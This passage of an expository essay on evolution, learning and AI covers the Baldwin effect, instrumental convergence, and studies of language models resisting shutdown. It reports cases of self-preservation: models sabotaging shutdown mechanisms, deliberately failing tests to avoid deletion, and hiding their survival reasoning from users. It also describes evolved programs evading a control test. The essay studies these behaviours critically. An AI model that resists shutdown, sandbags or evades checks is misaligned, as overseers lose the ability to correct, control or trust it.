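Those runs began with half of all genes correct, which makes the problem far easier. A random individual then has about a one in a million chance of having all 20 correct, compared with about one in a trillion at the original 25%. Two members of the team returned to the original conditions in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (Fontanari and Santos, 2017) and ran the simulation until all individuals were identical. With learning, the correct genes took over completely in 16.7% of runs, after about 2,000 generations on average. Without learning, they estimated the chance at about one in 11 million by extrapolating from easier starting conditions. The original claim about speed is therefore well supported, but only for starting conditions as hard as the original ones.

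Fontanari and Santos also argue that the 1987 runs did not show the Baldwin effect. The runs showed selection favoring the ability to learn, but the full effect requires the learned solution to become innate. Too much learning hinders this. If 1,000 trials are almost always enough to find the answer, an individual that inherits it has little advantage over one that learns it. The best limit for making all 20 connections innate was about 2^8, or 256, trials. Keesing and Stork (1991), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, had also found that too much or too little learning slowed evolution, in their case in networks that learned to recognize digits.

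A slope can also arise without learning. In Houghton's version, individuals don't learn but meet in random groups of four, and a group succeeds if each of the 20 correct genes is present in at least one member. The average number of correct genes per individual soon rose to 16. At that point a group succeeds 97% of the time, so there is little selection pressure for any individual to have all 20.

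How much of this happened in real animals is uncertain. Santos and colleagues see no clear evidence of the Baldwin effect in nature, and Hinton and Nowlan conceded that the effect matters little if evolution can usually proceed through small genetic changes that each improve fitness. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) notes that most simulations still use very simple genes and environments that hardly change.

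The model also assumes that an organism can tell when it has succeeded, an ability that Hinton and Nowlan point out has to exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. An animal might recognize success by a pleasant taste or the end of hunger, so the effect can make a skill innate only if the animal already has some goal that the skill serves. Le (2019), in *Evolving Self-Taught Neural Networks*, separated the goal from the skill in simulated foragers. Each forager had one network, fixed for life by its genes, that produced a teaching signal, and another that chose its movements and learned from that signal. Selection depended only on how much the foragers ate, and evolution combined with self-teaching did better than either alone. In this case the standard of success evolved, and the foragers learned much of the behavior that met it.

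### Evolving a good place to start

In Hinton and Nowlan's world, the right answer never changes. If it differs from one life to the next, no answer can become innate, but a good starting point for learning can. Suppose a walking robot's best step length is 40 cm on some ground and 60 cm on other ground, and the robot has time to correct half of its error. If it starts at 40 cm, it ends up 0 or 10 cm off. If it starts at 50 cm, it ends up 5 cm off on either kind of ground. When large errors are disproportionately harmful, 50 cm is the better innate setting, even though it is wrong on both kinds of ground, because learning can bring it close to the right length on either.

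An engineer can find such a setting by gradient descent. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) calculates how a small change in a network's starting weights would affect its error after it has learned a new task, then adjusts those weights to reduce the error. *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018) compared MAML with evolution. In each task, a network had to learn a sine wave of a different height and position from ten points, in five steps of gradient descent. Evolution selected networks by their error after learning, and the next generation inherited their starting weights but nothing they had learned. Evolution's results were comparable to MAML's, but it needed more data. The evolved network drew a sine wave before learning anything, so the general shape of the problem had become innate and the network had only the details left to learn.

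The team's second set of experiments compared three kinds of evolution on a simulated running cheetah, without using MAML. In the Baldwinian version, individuals learned but did not pass their learned weights to their offspring. In the Lamarckian version they did pass them on, and in the Darwinian version individuals did not learn.

- **Running at a set speed.** Lamarckian evolution did best and Darwinian worst. The target speed rose in small steps, so what the cheetah had just learned was a good start for the next target.
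- **Running forward and backward in turn.** Baldwinian evolution did best. Lamarckian evolution did worst, because its cheetahs got stuck running backward.

The second comparison rests on only five runs in all, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Inheriting what a parent learned helps if the child faces nearly the same task and hurts if it faces the opposite one. In the Baldwinian cheetahs, too, evolution sped up learning rather than replacing it, by increasing the size of their learning steps.

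Evolution can also prepare a network for tasks that none of its ancestors encountered. Miconi (2023), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, evolved networks of 70 neurons that received two signals in succession and had to give a yes-or-no response. Of the 16 possible rules for choosing the response, Miconi withheld one, "are the two signals the same?", along with its opposite, and used the other 14 during evolution. Each network had a lifetime of 400 trials in which rewards changed its connections. Networks with random starting weights hardly learned the withheld rule. After 1,000 generations, evolved networks learned it from rewards alone. They had inherited an ability to learn and remember, which suits a wide range of tasks better than any fixed response does.

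### The genomic bottleneck

Even where the world never changes, a large brain cannot inherit everything. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, and each is one of four kinds, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, which is less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. To say which neuron a connection leads to takes about 37 bits, because 2^37 is roughly 10^11. A complete list would need

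10^14 connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

or about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. A small worm has no such problem. *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of which ones connect would take about 91,000 bits, while its genome can hold around 200 million.

Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. A mammal's genome has to contain rules for wiring a brain, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbors", and a short rule can wire any number of neurons. Zador argues that animals nevertheless owe most of their behavior to such rules rather than to clever learning. Spiders hunt as soon as they are born, and colts walk within hours. The bottleneck may be useful, since rules that have to serve the whole brain are likely to be general. As evidence, Zador notes that genomes could be larger, since the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times the size of ours. But a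 human genome of that size would still be thousands of times too small to list every connection, so we would need general rules anyway.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested how much ability can pass through a bottleneck. They gave every neuron in a network a label of zeros and ones. A much smaller network, the "genome", received the labels of two neurons and calculated the strength of the connection between them. The researchers alternately trained the large network on its task and the small one to reproduce the large one's connection strengths. Then they used the small network to build a new large one and tested it before it had any training of its own.

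| Task | Compression | Score before training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% when fully trained, 10% by chance |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | the same |
| Small color photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% when fully trained, 10% by chance |
| The video game BeamRider | about 3,500-fold | nearly perfect | an uncompressed network needed hundreds of games |

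In the second row, 613 numbers replace 636,010, so innate ability can be considerable even when the genome is tiny compared with the brain.

It is less clear whether the bottleneck produces more general abilities. A compressed network built for digits learned to recognize clothes slightly more slowly than a network with random weights. Transfer from photographs to house numbers worked better, and a network built from the compressed version learned as quickly as one that inherited all the original weights. On the original tasks, compression gave the networks a higher starting score but did not make them learn faster.

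The most suggestive result comes from a simulated cheetah rewarded for moving forward. Ordinary training often produced cheetahs that tumbled on their heads or slid on their backs. With the bottleneck, the cheetahs ran normally and adapted to 50% stronger gravity much faster than cheetahs that had inherited uncompressed weights. The compression was only about fivefold, but it seems to have removed tricks that worked in just one setting. Yudkowsky and Soares have this kind of effect in mind when they say that a small genome favored real friendship over elaborate pretense.

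Both loops in these experiments used gradient descent, and Shuvaev and colleagues call the feedback from trained weights to the genome Lamarckian. The results are therefore about the size of the genome, not natural selection. If a small genome made some human trait general, an engineer could produce the same generality in a machine by imposing a similar limit.

### Is pretraining evolution or a lifetime?

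A language model has no genome, and researchers disagree about which part of its training corresponds to evolution. The answer determines which human traits we should compare with a model's priors, the predictions it makes before receiving any evidence about a particular case.

Jacob Buckman argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that pretraining corresponds to evolution and in-context learning to human learning. Pretraining is slow and expensive, and takes far more text than anyone could read. In-context learning, like human learning, is fast and needs only an explanation or a few examples. On this view, it is unfair to say that models need more data than children, because a child also benefits from everything its ancestors went through.

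If Buckman is right, a pretrained model's priors should work like people's innate priors, present at the start of every session and guiding what the model learns during it. Their content need not be the same, because pretraining fits a model's priors to text, while evolution fitted ours to survival. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see one, but a model doesn't need such a preference to predict text. Buckman also mentions two weaknesses of the analogy. A model at the start of a session can do far more than a baby, and its weights can hold more information than human DNA. Even a small language model with a billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 billion bits, compared with 6 billion for the human genome. A model's priors can therefore be much more detailed than anything a person inherits.

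Steven Byrnes takes the opposite view in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, where AGI means AI with general, human-level intelligence. Byrnes compares the genome to the code that engineers write, a human lifetime to training, and an adult to the trained model, so the engineers take the place of evolution. They may let a computer search for the best number of layers or learning step size, but Byrnes considers this optional because people still design the learning algorithm itself.

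On this mapping, the counterpart of innate human priors is whatever makes an untrained network learn some patterns more easily than others. These tendencies should resemble human priors only where engineers imitated the brain or where the same problem calls for the same bias. Convolutional networks are an example of both. Their design was partly inspired by the visual cortex, and it assumes that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, which is true of the visual world. As for instincts, Byrnes expects engineers to write their own reward functions and sees no need for a machine to have "instinctive reactions to big hairy spiders". On the same mapping, what a model gains from pretraining should resemble an educated adult's knowledge.

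Zador argues that an untrained network starts with much less than a newborn animal, so training has to supply both what an animal inherits from evolution and what it learns. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for this training as "supervised learning".

| Mapping | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of a lifetime's learning | Should a model's priors resemble innate human ones? |
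|---|---|---|---|
| Buckman | Pretraining | Learning in context | In their role, and in content where text and ancestral life share the same patterns |
| Byrnes | Engineers writing code | Training, including pretraining | Only in biases that come from the network's design |
| Zador | Training | Training | In part, mixed with the counterparts of learned ones |

In the finetuning experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, the models' biases followed their pretraining more than their finetuning. The experiment resembled a cross-fostering study, in which foster mothers raise the pups. The result seems to support Buckman, but Byrnes could expect it too, since a person's early childhood might also outweigh later instruction.

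Byrnes and Buckman differ more sharply over what a model can do after training. People who meet two conflicting ideas, such as a rule of economics and a study that contradicts it, revise what they know in the same way whether they are studying or solving a problem. A language model revises its weights only in training. When GPT-3 was new, Byrnes doubted that a model with fixed weights could keep building on what it had worked out, and expected human-level AI to keep changing its weights while in use. Models have since become much better at working through new problems with fixed weights, which favors Buckman. But they still lose what they worked out when a session ends unless somebody saves it as text or trains them on it, whereas a person's learning lasts.

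None of the three mappings accounts for copying from human writing. A language model's apparent fear of spiders, for example, could be copied, so it would not show that pretraining resembles evolution. Examining the weights would not reveal where the fear came from either, because a language model stores everything it has learned in a single set of numbers. Miconi's networks store the weights they are born with separately from the changes made by experience, so a researcher can erase a lifetime's learning and see what remains.

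## Self-preservation without evolution

Natural selection explains why animals try to stay alive, but language models did not evolve that way. In 2019, several leading AI researchers publicly debated whether machines would protect themselves anyway.

### The coffee argument

The debate began with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece in Scientific American by Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our primate ancestors, who used intelligence to gain social dominance and so leave more offspring. The two do not go together in every species. Orangutans are highly intelligent but live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. LeCun and Zador concluded that because AI systems "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection",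 these systems did not need a survival instinct and their intelligence could serve whatever goals people set.

A machine without that instinct could have another reason to survive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought that almost any task provides one, because a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of shutdown is 2%, pressing the button raises the robot's average reward from 0.98 to 1, so pressing it is the best policy even for a robot without fear or hatred.

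LeCun replied that nobody competent would build such a robot without safeguards. In the example, a penalty of more than 0.02 for pressing the button would be enough. He compared leaving out the penalty to building a car without brakes, and added that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has brought the coffee. Zador doubted that attacking people would be the best policy, since they might retaliate, and a very powerful robot could shield its off switch instead. This did not reassure Russell, who wanted to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off. He also argued that engineers often give machines the wrong objective. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook used to maximize clicks and later stopped.

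By then the disagreement was no longer about evolution. LeCun conceded in his reply that an unfinished task gives a machine some reason to keep running, but thought such reasons were much weaker than built-in drives. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher in the debate, concluded that the real question was whether people could reliably give machines the right goals.

### Instrumental convergence

Russell's argument is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement in 2012. Bostrom argued that some things would make success more likely for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

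*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) lists self-preservation, resources, information and greater intelligence among the usual candidates. Another is keeping one's present goals. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to prevent anyone from reprogramming it to want as few as possible, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the claim into a theorem. A small decision tree shows how it works. A robot cares only about its average reward in the long run, and it has two choices:

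- **Allow shutdown.** The robot stays off forever.
- **Stay on.** The robot can then settle in the kitchen, the hall or the garden.

Suppose that the four final states, being off and being in each of three rooms, have rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1, but we don't know which state has which reward. There are 24 ways to assign them. Allowing shutdown is best in the 6 where being off has the highest reward, and staying on is best in the other 18. Any four different numbers give the same result. With 100 rooms, staying on would be best in 100 of every 101 assignments.

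Turner and colleagues prove that "most" reward functions favor avoiding shutdown. By "most" they mean that they take any reward function, consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, and count how many favor avoiding shutdown. They define an agent's power in a given state as the best reward it could achieve from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot's power is 1/2 when it is off and 3/4 when it can choose among three rooms.

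The kitchen is also the best final state in only 6 of the 24 assignments. But a robot that prefers the garden can pass through the kitchen, whereas it can never leave the off state, so it has to avoid shutdown from the start. The same holds in the game Pac-Man if the "game over" screen is permanent. A player who stays alive can reach thousands of other states, so most reward functions favor avoiding the ghosts, even those unrelated to the game's score.

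The theorem covers optimal behavior in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned behavior. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that an agent whose learned goal fits its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But Turner has since warned that training a network with a reward does not necessarily make it pursue that reward, so optimal behavior may be a poor guide to what the network does.

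### Objections to counting goals

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that Bostrom's second step follows from the first. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that something can help an agent without the agent pursuing it. More money would help most people reach their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

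Thorstad's second objection is to counting final states. Suppose engineers replace the off state with Dreamland, a set of five harmless states that the robot can never leave, each a different way of counting sheep. There are now eight final states, and the highest reward falls in Dreamland in five of every eight assignments. By the same reasoning, most robots should choose Dreamland. If they would, engineers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if they wouldn't, because all five ways of counting sheep are much the same to them, then the number of states is also little evidence about shutdown.

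Finally, a real agent has particular goals, and reassigning them at random may produce goals that it could not easily have had. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but not one that Thorstad came close to having. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good reward functions, but think it may be hard to specify one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

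The Dreamland objection is much weaker against Russell's robot, because we know its goal is to fetch coffee. Neither being off nor counting sheep achieves that goal, so the robot has a reason to avoid both. That reason is limited, because the robot should step aside if a better one is ready to fetch the coffee.

Two other philosophers defend part of the convergence claim. Thorstad reports that Dmitri Gallow also expects very intelligent agents to favor keeping their options open, but Gallow argues that this need not mean taking power from people. Disempowering humanity could remove options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney proves that power is a convergent goal in a general model of decision trees, for agents that maximize their expected success. But he also proves that many choices can't be ranked by power unless we know what the agent wants. Information might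 give one agent more power than money would, but give another agent less. Survival is easier to rank, since an agent that no longer exists has no power.

### Three explanations for the same behavior

Three things could cause a language model to resist shutdown. It may have a survival motive, meaning it treats its own continuation as valuable in itself. It may use means-end reasoning, as Russell's robot does, and resist because shutdown would stop it from finishing a task. Or it may be imitating human text by doing what a character in that situation would do.

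| What changes | Survival motive | Means-end reasoning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is already finished | Resistance continues | Resistance stops | Depends on which stories the situation resembles |
| Instructions put shutdown ahead of the task | Some resistance remains | Resistance stops if the model's goal is to follow instructions | Resistance falls if the model plays an obedient assistant |
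| Shutdown means deletion, not a pause | Resistance rises | No change if the task stops either way | Resistance rises, as it would in a story about death |
| The prompt calls the situation a game | Resistance falls if the model concludes that it is safe | Little change if the goal is the same | Possibly a large change |
| Resisting would not work | Resistance falls | Resistance falls | Little change |

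The causes can also combine, since a model could acquire a lasting survival motive from human writing.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known test comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. Each model worked through a series of math problems and learned partway that asking for the next one would shut it down. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when it was told to allow shutdown. Other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so less often.

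Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined why. The team ran each of five versions 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted the model as complying only if it immediately took the step the instructions required.

| Version | Complied |
|---|---|
| Instructions do not mention shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions tell the model to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions put shutdown ahead of everything else | 100% |
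| The same, but shutdown also wipes the model and a newer one replaces it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The 7% figure makes the resistance look more common than it was, because the other 93% includes harmless actions such as submitting answers early. Each of the last three versions had no failures in 1,000 episodes, so its true failure rate is very probably below 0.3%. The clearest instructions also removed the effect in o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini.

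The last version fits LeCun's prediction that the reason for self-preservation ends with the task. A strong survival motive should also have appeared when the model faced deletion, though the model may not have believed the threat. In a third of the episodes where it did not comply under the original instructions, the model considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Palisade's attempt at clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it, and Google DeepMind found that its own wording worked better than Palisade's. A weak survival motive therefore remains possible.

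Google DeepMind attributes the model's resistance to shutdown to ambiguous instructions. A commenter objected that this explanation is compatible with instrumental convergence, because a model could recognize that staying on would help with its task and still give more weight to an explicit order. One of the researchers replied that the results show at most a narrow form of convergence, in which a model resists because shutdown would stop one particular task, and that they provide no evidence that training has given it a general tendency to preserve itself. Even the narrow form is enough to show that a machine can resist shutdown without having evolved.

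*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested means-end reasoning more directly. It gave ten models seven realistic computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. Some shortcuts would keep the model's computer or its work running, and others would gain it money or computing time. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those.

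When the rules forbade the shortcut, models took it in 4 of 210 trials if the official procedure worked and in 37 of 210 if that procedure could not finish the task. In another comparison, where the rules allowed the shortcut, the rate fell from about 8% to under 1% when the shortcut no longer helped. Telling the models that they faced permanent termination made no clear difference. Means-end reasoning predicts this pattern, but several of the tasks had little to do with the model's survival, so they were a weak test of a survival motive.

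### A world with energy and death

Means-end reasoning needs a goal, so an agent without an assigned task is a useful comparison. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a simple simulated world based on Sugarscape, an older model of societies competing for resources. Agents lose energy with every step and die when it runs out. They can gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill other agents and take their energy. In the basic version, the instructions covered these rules but included no goal.

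In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with little energy and none to gather. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and two Gemini models each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. One of the Gemini models stopped attacking, while the other still attacked half the time.

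They see GPT-4o's change as a sign that its earlier aggression came from a real survival instinct. Imitation explains the change at least as well, because a sentence about a game changes the kind of text the model is continuing. The original instructions already read like a survival story, with mentions of dying and killing and a request that the agents describe their feelings. The evidence is also thin. All the rates are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials for each. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and a difference that large in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

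In another experiment, agents had to fetch treasure. Three models tried in every trial when the path was safe but in only a third of trials when it crossed deadly poison. Three others, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, always went, even through the poison. If language-model training in general produced a survival instinct, it should not be missing from three of the eight models tested. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the survival behavior to human writing, but this is a guess because they did not vary the training text.

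### Changing one pressure at a time

A high rate of resistance is hard to interpret on its own, because a setup designed to provoke one kind of misbehavior might have provoked another just as easily. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, therefore measured how behavior changes with the situation. The researchers varied 12 features independently in 11 simulated workplaces and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. In one workplace, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive finds a message recommending that the assistant be discontinued, which it can hide or pass on.

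Järviniemi and colleagues measured effects on the odds of unsanctioned behavior, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts the same as a rise from 33% to 50%, because both double the odds. Giving the model a goal, or putting it in conflict with people's values, increased unsanctioned behavior in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect. Threats to the model had less consistent effects. Whether the behavior would achieve anything made little difference, although it should matter to an agent that wants to survive or to finish a task. The researchers take this as some evidence that models respond to whatever stands out in the story. They caution that the models may have missed the hints about whether an action would work, which were subtler than the threats and conflicts.

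*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of self-preservation itself. A simulated person gives an AI agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, give up access to a system or hand its work to a replacement. Across 15 models and 6,944 episodes, agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26.4% of cases. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the cases where agents did this, the person never got what they needed. The scenarios were designed to encourage self-preservation, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use.

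The definition covers resistance for any reason, so the total does not separate the three causes. Changing one part of a scenario tells us more:

- **Restriction instead of permanent deletion.** Cases in which an agent's resistance blocked the outcome fell from 24% of episodes to 12%. Resistance that agents justified by their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while resistance they justified by the task stayed at 12%.
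- **Someone else can do the work.** Resistance justified by the task fell from 12% to about 6%, and resistance justified by the agent's own fate did not change.
- **A better successor is available.** Cases in which resistance blocked the outcome fell by 5 percentage points, which could be chance.

Means-end reasoning predicts the second result. It explains the first less easily, because a restricted agent may be as unable to finish its task as a deleted one. Palisade had found a similar but smaller effect. Telling models that they would never run again modestly increased sabotage in those that already resisted.

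Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios that differed in who or what would be harmed. Agents taking a short knowledge test gave wrong answers on purpose in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion, compared with 5% when the score had no consequences. But agents also protected other things. When asked to uninstall themselves and delete their memory, they resisted in 10% of episodes, compared with 54% when the memory held a free clinic's only copy of its notes. When a cost cut would remove a service that did not qualify for protection, they shielded it in 64% of episodes if it was an ordinary tool and 51% if it was the agent itself.

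*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model changes its advice when its role changes. The model recommends whether to replace an AI system, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement, using the same performance figures. Recommending itself both times suggests bias. This bias was strongest when the replacement was less than 2% better. However, the replacement's assigned role is to advocate for its own installation, so a model could also recommend itself both times by playing both roles well.

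### What the tests can separate

Means-end reasoning has the best support. It explains why Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted shutdown after its task, why models took forbidden shortcuts mainly when nothing else would work, and why agents resisted less when someone else could do the task. It does not easily explain why agents deliberately failed a test to avoid deletion, or why they resisted deletion more than restriction. A survival motive and imitation both predict these results, and current tests cannot distinguish between them.

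Asking the models why they preserved themselves does not settle the question. In 35 of the 79 episodes in which the model gpt-oss-120b preserved itself, its private reasoning was mainly about its own survival, but its messages to the person gave this reason in only 17 of those 35. Another model, Kimi K3, described the situation as a test in 95% of its recorded reasoning and still preserved itself in 29% of episodes. It may have been playing a part, or it may have had a motive strong enough to affect its behavior even in a probable test.

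A learner that has never seen human text could not be imitating it. Turner and colleagues point out that in Atari video games, avoiding death helps a program rewarded only for curiosity as well as one trying to finish the game. Such a program has a reason to stay alive that doesn't depend on evolution, human writing or valuing survival for its own sake. To separate imitation from a survival motive in language models, researchers could change how the training text portrays death and AI, then repeat the comparison between deletion and restriction. If the gap between the two changed with the text, it would have come from human writing, though the model might still have learned a real motive from that writing.

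## Whether AI systems are coming under natural selection

Gradient descent trains one network at a time, but people then decide which networks to keep, copy and build on. If these decisions amount to natural selection, they could give AI systems motives whatever the systems were trained to do. For example, a model trained only to predict text might resist shutdown because the models in its lineage that were easy to remove have disappeared.

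### From three conditions to selfish machines

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. They will vary, because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. They will inherit traits, because developers build new models by copying or modifying old ones, and reuse designs and data that worked before even when they train a model from scratch. And they will differ in success, because people copy and imitate some systems more than others. Hendrycks counts any resemblance between successive versions as inheritance, so his argument does not require machines that reproduce themselves.

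Usefulness helps a system spread, but Hendrycks points out that seeming useful, gaining influence and being hard to switch off can help too. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, so companies that use the first kind may outcompete companies that use the second. Hendrycks calls such systems selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

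Suppose that companies start with equal numbers of two AI assistants, one that is easy to remove and one that has become part of daily operations. Each year they drop 20% of the first kind and 10% of the second. After ten years, 11% of the first and 35% of the second remain, so about three-quarters of the remaining assistants are of the second kind. This can happen without either assistant wanting to survive. But if companies also install 20 new copies of the first kind for every 100 that remain each year, and no new copies of the second, the first kind declines by only 4% a year and becomes more common than the second. The outcome depends on both what people choose to copy and what they find hard to remove.

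### Breeding for docility

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development could meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces, which compares evolving populations along several dimensions instead of dividing them into Darwinian and non-Darwinian.

| | Typical natural selection | AI development |
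|---|---|---|
| Copying | Very accurate, with a few random errors | Often exact, and changes may be errors or deliberate |
| Transmission | Mostly from parent to offspring | Also between lineages, as companies borrow ideas |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Foresight | None | Engineers predict what changes will do and choose which to keep |

Animal and plant cells make at most about one error per 10 billion base pairs when copying DNA, or roughly one for every three copies of a genome the size of ours. Copying this accurate preserves good designs but still supplies some variation. Perfect file copying would supply none, so variation among AI systems may have to come mainly from their designers.

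Borrowing between lineages also weakens selection. If the most useful model happened to have a selfish tendency, it would pass that tendency to its descendants as they spread. But if rivals copied only the useful feature, the model would lose its advantage and the selfish tendency would spread little.

Boudry and Friederich emphasize foresight most, and compare AI development to domestication, which biologists usually define as human control of an animal's reproduction. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. This meets Lewontin's three conditions as fully as competition between wolves does, but it favors the opposite of selfishness. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on selection being blind, which Lewontin's conditions don't require. Market competition alone doesn't make selection blind, since airlines compete fiercely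 and flying has still become safer, partly because passengers and regulators demand safety.

Domestication does not guarantee safety, because some breeders want fighting dogs and some armies want lethal machines. A selfish AI might also understand what its breeders want and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Their reply only partly succeeds, because the first trace of selfishness could come from means-end reasoning or human writing, and selection would only have to spread it.

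The philosophers Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could come to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they "go feral". Such systems would copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money, and these traits could develop over many generations. Boudry and Friederich add that very intelligent machines might instead plan their own evolution, in which case selection would still not be blind.

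### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens.

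Ecosystems of this kind already exist on a small scale. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes two that the PNAS paper discusses. In Tierra, which the biologist Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago, programs with no assigned goal copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Some evolved into parasites, which lacked the resource-intensive copying instructions and used their neighbors' instead. Hosts then evolved resistance, and new parasites exploited the old parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them. In Avida, a later system, each program had its own protected memory and earned rewards for logic tasks, but when researchers let hosts and parasites evolve together, conflict still drove the evolution of more complex abilities.

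Programs in Avida also evolved to evade a test meant to limit their copying speed, as Joel Lehman and colleagues recounted in 2020. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's designers, wanted to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, he tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognize the test's unchanging inputs and stop copying while it ran. When Ofria varied the inputs, programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed such a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster than its rivals whenever it performed the task outside the test.

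Ofria controlled which mutants survived the test but not their reproduction afterward, so his experiment combines the two scenarios. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Ofria's experiment supports this warning and also shows that evading a test requires neither intelligence nor an intention to deceive.

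Müller and colleagues give a second reason to distrust the comparison with farm animals. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them harder to control, but breeding AIs for intelligence may. Breeders could therefore gradually lose control of the AIs' reproduction, even if none of them wants a disobedient AI.

Boudry answered in an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and PNAS published a shorter version as a letter. He points out that chess programs have become far stronger than any person without becoming harder to control. The PNAS paper had also argued that control is already spread among many people, because anyone can modify an openly available model and some users select for engagement or the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners with different tastes produced many kinds of crop and dog, so spreading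 control among many people may make it less likely that all AI systems become selfish.

Boudry applies the same test to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. The PNAS paper presented it as a step toward open-ended evolution. But which agents produce offspring depends largely on their scores on coding tests that people chose, so he counts the system as an example of breeding.

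In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behavior, which may not reveal rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions and spread by exploiting security flaws. These studies make the ecosystem scenario more plausible, though the three researchers acknowledge that the copying did not result from evolution. An AI system can copy itself to another computer without starting a population in which some variants do better than others.

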